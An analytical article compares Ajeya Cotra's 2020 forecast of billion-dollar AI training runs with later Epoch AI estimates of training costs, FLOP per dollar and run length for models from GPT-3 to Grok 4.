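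The largest source of doubt is the price of Google's chips, called TPUs, which Google designs for itself and doesn't sell. The researchers took a low figure based on what a chip costs to manufacture and a high figure based on comparable Nvidia chips, then used the geometric mean. For the fourth-generation TPU, the low figure was about $2,200, the high one $12,100 and the mean $5,200. Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on TPUs, used more than twice as much computation as GPT-4, but its estimated cost is lower, at $30 million. Part of the difference is a real saving, because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, and part may be an error in the assumed price.

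On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

Staff account for a much larger share of the cost when development is included. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of the development cost, or roughly a fifth to a third excluding their equity. These estimates are rough. The team counted the contributors named on each paper, assumed that each typically spent about a fifth of a working year on the project, and used salary data from public websites. Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, has the highest staff share. GPT-4's paper lists 284 and GPT-3's lists 25. Hardware spending over the whole of development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, but the staff share hardly changed.

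The study's best-known result is its forecast that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The forecast starts from GPT-4, which cost $40 million and came out in March 2023, and assumes that costs grow 2.4 times a year, or about 28 times over the whole period. The ends of the growth rate's 90% interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion. But in April 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

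### Why Epoch AI's current figure is higher

Epoch AI reports on its dashboard, updated in November 2026, that training costs are growing 3.5× a year, but does not say how it calculated this. Over five years, costs would grow about 525-fold at that rate, compared with about 80-fold at 2.4× a year.

The 3.5 appears to come from dividing growth in computation by growth in computation per dollar: if the first is fivefold a year and the second about 1.4-fold, spending grows about 3.5-fold. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, reasoned this way in an interview with Fortune (2024), where he offset 4× growth in computation by a 1.3× gain in efficiency and concluded that costs were roughly tripling. The dashboard's growth rate for computation has since risen to 5×, and it puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year since 2023, which together imply that spending grows about 3.4-fold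 a year.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of each model and fitted a line to the estimates, which gave growth of 2.4 times per year. Three features of this method lower the result.

One is the starting date of their trend line, which falls in the period when DeepMind and OpenAI were training expensive game-playing systems. Epoch's cost table, which Cottier and Rahman (2024) published as *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, lists AlphaGo Zero (2017) at $600,000 and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) at $4,000. Including the Go programs flattens the trends in both cost and computation. The dashboard's fivefold rate excludes those programs.

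The growth rate also depends on which models are counted. The 2024 study included the ten largest of any kind, not only language models. If hardware performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.38 each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, then 2.4-fold annual growth in cost corresponds to 3.3-fold annual growth in computation, well below the rate for language models.

TPU prices account for much of the remaining difference. Model-by-model cost estimates include the low price of Google's chips, while dividing computation by the general price trend for chips does not. When Cottier and colleagues excluded models trained on TPUs, their growth factor rose to 3.0, with an interval that includes 3.5.

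Neither rate fits the record runs very well. GPT-3 cost $2 million. Growth of 2.4× a year from there would have led to a run costing about $175 million in July 2025, and growth of 3.5× a year to one costing $1.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, which implies growth of 2.9× a year since GPT-3. Growth since GPT-4 is also close to threefold a year. But the average depends heavily on the starting model. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in 2019 according to Epoch AI, twice as much as GPT-3. Growth from OpenAI Five to Grok 4 was only 2.4× a year.

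Threefold a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of the most expensive training run has grown since 2020. The estimate of 3.5× a year is plausible for large language models as a group, if hardware is priced at what Nvidia's customers pay. The cost table's title gives a doubling every eight months, which is 2.8× a year, but the text beneath it gives 2.4×.

Estimates made before GPT-4 were lower still. In the January 2023 analysis, Cottier found that the cost of large-scale systems had grown by only 1.6× (0.2 orders of magnitude) a year since 2015. The cost of machine learning systems in general had grown by about 3.1× a year. The large-scale sample had 25 systems and ended in mid-2022. Its most expensive run was Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, at $3.3 million. Cottier thought early outliers such as AlphaGo explained much of the gap but still concluded that spending on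 the largest runs was growing more slowly. GPT-4 came out six weeks after the analysis and cost about ten times as much as any system in the sample.

### Cotra's path to a billion dollars

Cotra thought it quite likely that some developer would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Her best guess for 2025 was $1 billion, with $300 million as a conservative alternative. All figures are in 2020 dollars. The dates refer to when a developer finishes a run, and she expected the public to hear about it later.

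Cotra reasoned, in a passage quoted in Hadshar's appendix, that spending would have to double about every six months to get from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion in five years. She considered this consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford. For the pace, she relied on a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, which found that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. She was therefore already assuming a marked slowdown when she had spending grow fourfold a year.

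Later data on more models made the 2018 trend look unusual. Researchers found that training computation was doubling about every six months. The growth rate Cotra forecast for spending turned out to match that of computation, but spending has to grow more slowly than computation whenever chips get cheaper.

Her second premise was that the money existed. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A billion-dollar run would have used up less than 1% of Microsoft's cash. What a company *would* spend was a harder question. Cotra judged that there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs of a few hundred million dollars on the strength of promising research alone, before the models earned much. A billion is somewhat beyond that, and the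 argument for it rests more on the trend than on the budgets. (After 2025 she expected spending to double only about every two years.)

She also argued that the published record understated what companies were already doing. She guessed that the largest unreleased or proprietary run, perhaps for a model behind Google Translate or Google Assistant, was two to eight times larger than AlphaStar's and had cost $2–8 million. Her guess makes the 2020 target much easier to reach, because getting to $20 million within a year takes two doublings from $5 million instead of more than four from $1 million.

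The forecast for the three dates does not follow a single exponential curve, because it grows fastest in the first year. It rises fourfold from the end of 2020 to the end of 2021, and at that rate it would have passed $1 billion in the autumn of 2023. Reaching $1 billion at the start of 2025 takes growth of only 2.3× a year after 2021, or 1.9× if the deadline is the end of 2025.

In August 2022, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than before, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. That reason had largely disappeared by 2023, when the industry was buying AI chips so quickly that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Her small downward revision was still in the right direction.

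### The forecast against the runs

The table compares Epoch's amortised costs with Cotra's forecast. Values between her dates are interpolated assuming steady growth, with spending reaching $1 billion at the start of 2025. The value for GPT-3 extends the fourfold yearly growth backwards from the end of 2020.

| Model | Release | Amortised cost | Cotra's path at that date | Path ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
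| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million | $9 million | 4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | $4 million | $59 million | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | $220 million | 6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | $410 million | 14 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | at least $1 billion | 2 |

No known run met the target for 2020. Training GPT-3 cost $2 million on the amortised measure. One team in the XPT used $4.6 million, which is about what one would expect from the usual ratio between rental and amortised cost. Even developing GPT-3 as a whole, including staff, probably cost less than $10 million. Cotra's multiplier of two to eight for unreleased runs would raise the $4.6 million to $9–37 million, which could reach the target, but no company has disclosed a run of that size from 2020.

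The miss for 2021 is harder to explain by a hidden run. Megatron-Turing NLG, the most expensive known run of that year, cost $4 million, or perhaps $8 million at rental prices. Even at the higher figure, a hidden run would have had to cost ten times as much to reach $80 million.

Spending on the most expensive run had stopped growing. OpenAI Five cost $4 million in 2019, and no run in Epoch's table cost more until GPT-3.5, at $5 million, in November 2022. Training compute kept growing over those three years, but PaLM, the largest run of early 2022, cost Google only about $3 million on its own chips. The superforecasters in the XPT made their predictions at the end of this period, and their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4, released a few months later, cost more than that.

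GPT-4 raised the record cost about eightfold. OpenAI trained it during 2022, so at rental prices it reached Cotra's forecast of $80 million less than a year late. Dating GPT-4 by its training run instead of its release also narrows the gap with her projected path. If the run ended in the late summer of 2022, her projection for that date was about $140 million, 3.5 times GPT-4's amortised cost and less than twice its rental cost.

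Gemini Ultra was the largest run by computation, but it did not set a record for cost. The table probably exaggerates its shortfall because Cottier and colleagues assumed a low price for TPUs. If a TPU were worth as much as a comparable Nvidia chip, the hardware part of the estimate would be a little over twice as high, and the run would have cost about $70 million, still only a sixth of the path.

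Costs then flattened again. The most expensive 2024 run in Epoch's table is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million, far below Amodei's figure of nearly $1 billion for that year. But the table has no figures for Grok 3 or GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 after training that must have begun in 2024. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 works out at about $200 million. If Grok 3's pretraining used 100,000 H100s for three months, it took about 220 million chip-hours, which would cost $440 million at $2 per chip-hour.

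At the date Cotra named, the largest run cost a little under half of her best guess and more than her conservative figure. Adjusting for inflation makes the miss slightly worse, because $1 billion in 2020 had the buying power of nearly $1.2 billion in 2023, and Epoch's table uses 2023 prices. Missing by a factor of two or three after five years is a good result for a quantity that rose more than a hundredfold. The intermediate targets were off by much more, and anyone who checked the forecast at the end of 2021 would have concluded it was badly wrong.

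### How firm is the figure for Grok 4?

Epoch AI arrived at $490 million in two ways. It first multiplied the estimated 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour (90% interval). It also added the value the chips would lose during the run to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity comes to between $25 million and $62 million, so the hardware accounts for about nine-tenths of the total.

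Rental and amortised costs usually differ by a factor of two, but here the medians are identical because the rental price is so low that it leaves a cloud provider almost no margin over the cost of owning the chips. At twice that price, renting H100s for the same run would have cost nearly a billion dollars.

The price per chip-hour is less uncertain than the number of hours. Varying the price across Epoch's interval moves the total only between $467 million and $541 million. But if Grok 4's reinforcement learning took as much chip time as Grok 3's pretraining, the two stages together would take about 440 million H100-hours and cost nearly $900 million. Unlike the FLOP estimate, the dollar estimate doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips worked, because a chip-hour costs the same either way.

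### Has any run passed $1 billion?

The answer is yes, by a wide margin, if the cost includes buying the whole cluster. Cottier and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4's cluster implies a price of $32,000 per chip. At that price, Grok 4's 100,000 chips would cost $3.2 billion, and its H100s are more expensive than GPT-4's A100s. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, provides a second estimate, which includes buildings. Epoch AI puts its capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the hardware and buildings for Grok 4 would cost about $5 billion.

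Development cost has probably passed $1 billion as well. Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost 2.25 times as much as the final run. At the same ratio, Grok 4's hardware would have cost $1.1 billion, excluding salaries. Cottier and colleagues' full range of ratios, 1.2 to 4, gives a cost of $590 million to $2 billion. More recent evidence favours the upper part of that range. Epoch AI concluded from the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that developing a model costs much more in total than its final run.

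No published estimate of the computing cost of a single final training run, which is what Cotra forecast, has reached $1 billion. Grok 4's run cost an estimated $490 million. If costs had grown 2.4× a year from there, a run would have reached $1 billion by about May 2026, or by about February 2026 if they had grown 3.5× a year.

GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI hasn't said what it cost. A three-month run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $780 million at the price per FLOP that Epoch's figures imply for Grok 4, or around $500 million after allowing for about a year of chip improvement at the dashboard's rate. Astra would have cost more than $1 billion only if OpenAI used considerably more chips than it mentioned or ran them for twice as long.

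The forecast by Cottier and colleagues is for the start of 2027, a few weeks from now. Developers can afford to meet it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At late-2026 prices, $1 billion buys roughly 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the amount used to train Grok 4.

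## How much computation a dollar buys, and how long runs last

A billion dollars bought about 10²⁶ FLOP at the price Cotra assumed for 2020, and ten times as much at the price Epoch AI's estimates imply for Grok 4. Most of the difference comes from faster chips, but FLOP per dollar also depends on what a developer pays for its chips and how well it uses them.

### What sets the price of a FLOP

For rented chips, the calculation is

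FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

Epoch AI uses the same relation to convert FLOP into dollars. Cotra's reference chip, the V100, peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit format. At one-third utilisation and $1 an hour, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The number format affects both a chip's peak speed and how fast the price of that speed appears to fall. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) measured this price for GPUs, the graphics chips that developers use for training. At the pace it found, a tenfold fall in price would take about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in a single step, which correspond to yearly gains in speed per dollar of 1.14×, 1.26× and 1.58×. The fastest rate is the most relevant to training, because neural networks consist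 almost entirely of multiplications followed by additions. But part of that rate came from adding special circuits for these operations, which chip designers can do only once.

Utilisation also varies between developers. The team behind BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, reported 150 trillion operations per second on each A100, or 48% of the chip's peak. Epoch AI found utilisation estimates for only 22 of the large models it studied, whose average rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. That growth can't continue for long, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and real runs stay well below that.

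Large customers rarely pay the advertised price. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be much lower than the public ones. They judged the listed price for a three-year commitment the best guide to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter rental. By 2025 an H100 usually rented for about $2 an hour, and Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 when it estimated OpenAI's spending. That range alone makes FLOP per dollar uncertain by a factor of two.

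### The 2020 assumption

Cotra put AlphaStar's training run at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and its cost at about $1 million, which gives 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This is close to the 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for a V100 at the one-third utilisation she assumed.

She then assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much each year as the year before. Her model's spreadsheet has 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, after two halvings in five years, so its starting value must be a round 10¹⁷. Starting from AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10¹⁷ would have given 5.2 × 10¹⁷ for 2025, a small difference compared with the later correction.

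The halving time was a compromise between two trends. From 2008 to 2018, the price of computation had halved only about every 3.5 years. In passages quoted by Hadshar, Cotra argued that this recent trend was more informative and probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But prices had fallen faster over a much longer period, through more than one kind of hardware, and she didn't think a ten-year slowdown should be extended over many decades. A technical adviser also told her that the new A100 improved on the V100 enough to suggest a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years.

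Cotra checked the trend against a list of possible improvements, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises. Over about twenty years, she expected a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors and a factor of 6 from designing chips specifically for deep learning (3 from moving data around less and 2 from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers). If chip designs then stabilised, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more years, sell each design for longer and produce it more cheaply, and she allowed a factor of 2 for each. The product is 144, equivalent to a halving every 2.8 years. This is slightly slower than a halving every 2.5 years, which would give 256 over the same period.

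She had little confidence in her hardware forecasts. She considered them "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert about them. She trusted her own forecasts more for the years up to about 2040 than for later years.

### The correction of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra concluded that her starting price had been too pessimistic for three reasons.

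| Correction | Range she gave | Factor she used |
|---|---|---|
| The A100, released in 2020, did more per dollar than the V100 | 2–3 | 2.5 |
| Big companies paid less than $1 an hour for a V100 | 2–3 | 2.5 |
| Utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All three | 6–13.5 | 9.4 |

Multiplying 4 × 10¹⁷ by 9.4 gives 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, her revised figure for 2025. She kept the halving time of 2.5 years, which she understood had roughly held, so the correction raised her figure for every year by the same factor.

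Each of the three reasons is sound. The V100 dated from 2018, so it suited an estimate for 2018 or 2019 better than one for 2020. Prices collected by Cottier and colleagues support a somewhat smaller gain from the A100, which was 1.9 times as fast as the V100 per dollar of purchase price. The A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020 and had a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while the V100 had sold for about $11,500 in 2018.

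The product of the three is harder to defend. An A100 at 50% utilisation performs 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. For a dollar to buy 9.4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, as the corrected path implies, an A100 would have had to cost 60 cents an hour. But a new A100 cluster cost about $32,000 per chip, and under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rule, even an owner would have lost about $1.17 in value per chip every hour, before electricity. That hourly loss fell to about 60 cents in 2022, when the chips were two years old.

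The first two corrections probably overlap. A large customer could get a V100 cheaply in 2020 partly because the chip was old by then, and would not have gotten the same discount on a newly released chip.

### What developers got for their money

Dividing each run's FLOP by its amortised cost gives the computation developers actually got per dollar. The table compares these results with Cotra's two paths at each model's release date, in units of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

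| Model | Release | FLOP per dollar | 2020 path | 2022 path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 17 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 33 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10 | 4.6 | 43 |

All of these models except Gemini Ultra were trained on Nvidia chips. Their developers got 1.4 to 2.2 times as much computation per dollar as Cotra originally forecast, and between a seventh and a quarter of what she forecast after her correction. She was right to raise her forecast, but she raised it far too much, and her first estimate for 2025 was closer than her second. Grok 4's 10¹⁸ is about 2.5 times the 4 × 10¹⁷ she gave in 2020, while the 3.8 × 10¹⁸ she gave in 2022 is nearly four times Grok 4's figure.

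The 2020 path looks even more accurate with rental prices, which she originally used. GPT-4's run would have cost about $80 million at those prices, so each dollar would have bought 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost exactly the original prediction. GPT-3's run would have cost $4.6 million, and each dollar would have bought less computation than predicted.

BLOOM is a useful check because its developers published the chip-hours and the speed they reached. The final run used 1.16 million A100-hours to perform 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier and colleagues estimated that it cost $2 million at cloud prices or $0.8 million on the amortised measure, which gives 3.2 × 10¹⁷ or 7.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Even the higher figure is about half of what the corrected path predicted for 2022, although BLOOM's developers had the newer chip and nearly the utilisation that Cotra assumed. Most of the shortfall must therefore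 come from the price of a chip-hour.

Grok 4's figure could well be too high, because it uses the higher estimate of the model's training compute. The lower estimate, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, gives 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is also what an H100 delivers at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit format, xAI would have had to pay 47 cents an hour per H100 to match Cotra's 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

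Hadshar reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, based on an Epoch AI estimate that the price of computation had already fallen below even the corrected forecast for 2025. Estimates of computation per dollar can come out that high if they count only the purchase price of the chip. A $30,000 H100 running continuously at its peak speed for four years would perform 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. But developers must also pay for servers, a network and electricity, and no chip trains at its peak speed, so the lower figures from actual runs are a better guide to what a budget will buy.

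Google may be an exception. Gemini Ultra's 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar was within a factor of two of the corrected path, but the price of Google's chips is so uncertain that this figure could be several times too high or too low.

### How fast chips have become cheaper

Cotra's yearly factor of 1.32 has proved more accurate than her starting levels. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of 1.43 a year, or 1.30 with the lower estimate for Grok 4. These yearly averages compare only two training runs, so studies of many chips are better evidence.

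Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs commonly used in machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of their day. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports speed and price separately for chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed in 16-bit format doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Dividing speed by price gives a doubling of speed per dollar every two years. For 32-bit arithmetic, where speed doubled every 1.67 years, the result is 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed.

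| Measurement | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 2.5 years | 1.32 |
| Epoch AI, top GPUs | 2.95 years | 1.26 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 1.40 |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 1.32 |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 16-bit | 2.0 years | 1.41 |
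| Epoch AI, chips sold since 2023 | 1.7 years | 1.49 |

The last row uses a different method. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 types, and divided it by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold in larger numbers therefore count for more. The fitted growth rate for performance per dollar is 1.49× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.36 to 1.66.

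For the first year and a half, until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year, because most buyers were still getting the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. The table is calculated from Epoch's sales and price data, with the value for an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
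|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

The rate depends heavily on where the series starts and stops. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 1.40× a year. Progress would seem to have almost stopped if the series ended in mid-2024, while the computation a dollar buys would seem to double about every year if the series began then.

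The flat period also shows that a seller can keep much of a new chip's advantage by charging more for it. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit format, but in 2023 it cost about two and a half times as much, so it gave only around a quarter more speed per dollar. Nvidia could charge that much because demand was high. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves look far better in speed per dollar. By late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times the peak performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price.

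Not all of the measured gain helps with training. Epoch's measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip scores no higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. But the score of the GB300, the newer of the two main Blackwell chips, is equivalent to about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit format, while Blackwell chips actually reach only 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in that format. The difference must come from extra speed in shorter formats. A developer who trains in 16-bit format would get about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar from the GB300 as from the H100, instead of 2.3 times.

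A jump in chip sales also takes time to reach training runs. Grok 4 trained on H100s, so its 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar does not reflect Blackwell chips. The large runs of 2026 are the first that could benefit, but their developers have published too little for anyone to calculate what they paid.

Cotra's rate was slightly too low. At 1.4× a year, a dollar buys 5.4 times as much computation after five years, compared with 4 times at her 1.32×. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty about what xAI paid per FLOP.

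### Longer runs

Developers have also run their chips for longer. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into three parts for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | about 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

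Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from logarithms. Multiplied together, the factors give growth of 3.65× a year, a little below the 4.17× a year that Epoch measured directly for compute. Most of the gap arises because some models have a known chip count but no known duration, or the reverse. For models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.27× a year. Among only the five largest models, the number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth, a larger share than in the full set.

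In a later analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, training time doubles about every two years.

There is an economic reason why this can't continue indefinitely. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a very long run will lose to a rival that starts later with better chips and better algorithms. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which disputes the model, derives its simplest version. A developer must finish by a date *T* and chooses a starting date *S*, when it buys its chips. The computation it gets per dollar is

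(*T* − *S*) × *H*(*S*)

where *H*(*S*) is the hardware's speed per dollar on the day of purchase. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. If *H* grows at a continuous rate *g*, the product is largest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. With *g* = 0.281 a year, equivalent to a yearly factor of 1.32, the best length is about three and a half years.

Better algorithms shorten it a great deal, because a developer that starts later can use those too. *The longest training run* gave these limits:

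| What improves while a developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.55 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.22 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 2.5 months |

The last limit was too short, since GPT-4's run in 2022 probably took more than 90 days. Epoch has since dropped growing budgets from its main scenario, because a developer with more money can add chips to a run that has already started. Its updated rates of improvement are 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware. The sum of their natural logarithms gives *g* = 1.40 and a limit of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). Extending the trend in run length, Epoch expects frontier models to reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

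A training run somewhat shorter or longer than the optimal 8.6 months achieves almost as much. Suppose the deadline is twelve months away. A developer that starts at once gets twelve months of work at today's efficiency. One that waits 3.4 months and trains for 8.6 gets the equivalent of 12.8 months, about 6% more, and one that waits six months and trains for six gets 12.1. By this argument, nobody should plan a three-year run, but a developer with other reasons to train for a full year loses little by doing so. The optimal length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If chips stopped improving altogether, it would rise only to about eleven months.

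### When run length counts twice

Astral Codex Ten multiplies run length by spending and FLOP per dollar, and treats it as a factor that Cotra ignored. Whether it belongs in the product depends on what the spending covers. A run's total can be calculated from the cost of the run:

FLOP = cost of the run × FLOP per dollar

or from the price of the cluster:

FLOP = purchase price × sustained FLOP/s per dollar of hardware × seconds

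One run can illustrate both formulas. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that cost $32,000 each, including servers and networking. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and would rent for $2 an hour. The developer first plans a run of 100 days, then extends it to 140.

| | 100 days | 140 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cost of the run | $480 million | $672 million | ×1.4 |
| FLOP per dollar of rent | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | none |
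| Purchase price of the cluster | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | none |
| Sustained FLOP/s per dollar of hardware | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Length in seconds | 8.6 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | ×1.4 |
| Total FLOP, by either formula | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | ×1.4 |

The rent in the first formula already includes the extra forty days, so multiplying by run length again would give 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the longer run, which is 40% too much. The purchase price doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, so the second formula needs run length as a separate factor. Amortised cost behaves like rent, because the chips lose more of their value and use more electricity the longer they run.

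In Epoch's decomposition, the number of chips grew by 1.69× a year, the length of runs by 1.53×, and the speed of chips by 1.41×, so training compute grew by 3.65× a year. If the price of a chip-hour stayed constant, the cost of a run grew by 1.69 × 1.53, or 2.59× a year, and FLOP per dollar grew by 1.41×. Multiplying these two rates gives 3.65×. If chip prices stayed constant, the purchase price of the cluster grew by only 1.69× a year, which must be multiplied by both 1.41 and 1.53 to reach 3.65×. Multiplying the growth in run cost by both counts the growth in run length twice and gives 5.6× a year, which overstates training compute by a factor of more than eight after five years.

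Chip prices have risen, but this doesn't fix the mixed formula. A higher price per chip-hour raises the cost of a run and lowers FLOP per dollar by the same factor, so the total FLOP stays the same.

Cottier and colleagues used the relationship between the two formulas to check their results. They divided the 2.4× yearly growth in amortised cost by an earlier estimate of 1.2× for run length, which implied that the purchase price of clusters grows by 2.0× a year, compared with their direct estimate of 2.5×. They attributed the difference to the different models in each sample. The relationship holds by arithmetic for any single run, but the growth rates are not precise enough to confirm it.

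Cotra defined willingness to spend as the cost of the computation for one training run, so her forecast already allows for longer runs. She didn't forecast run length separately, and didn't need to, because a developer could reach her billion dollars by using more chips, more expensive chips or more time. Astral Codex Ten describes willingness to spend as money for chips and data centres, and under that definition run length is an extra factor. In its projection of future model sizes, Epoch AI also defines investment as the purchase price of the cluster. Comparing those figures with Cotra's requires first converting one kind of spending into the other.

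Run length still matters for future spending growth because it is the factor closest to its limit. If training compute is growing fivefold a year and runs are getting 1.4 times longer each year, the other factors together multiply compute by about 3.6 a year. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth will fall to that rate unless developers expand their clusters faster. Growth in the cost of a run would slow by the same factor, from 3.5× a year on Epoch's current estimate to 2.5×.

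## The largest run as a share of a company's computing budget

Cotra expected growth in spending on the largest run to slow after 2025, from doubling every six months to doubling about every two years. She worked out the slower rate from a guess about how much a company could spend on a transformative model by 2040. That guess depends on how a project's budget is divided between the final run and everything else.

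### From a 2040 budget to a growth rate

The projection starts from a developer that has already paid for a billion-dollar run in 2025 and thinks a larger one might produce a transformative model. In the rest of Cotra's argument, which Hadshar quotes, the largest technology companies had enough cash to put tens of billions into such a project fairly quickly, and only a few executives at each would have to agree. Their market values were about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a single risky venture, which would add $100–500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. She guessed that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on the project by about 2040.

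Cotra estimated that salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments would bring a project's total cost to between 2 and 10 times the cost of computation for its final training run. She settled on $100 billion for the final run.

Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to about two years, but her model uses 2.5 years, which gives only $64 billion in 2040. Other values within her ranges would have given quite different rates.

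| Project budget in 2040 | Project ÷ final run | Final run in 2040 | Doubling time from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 2 | $250 billion | 1.9 years |
| $300 billion | 3 | $100 billion | 2.3 years |
| $200 billion | 10 | $20 billion | 3.5 years |

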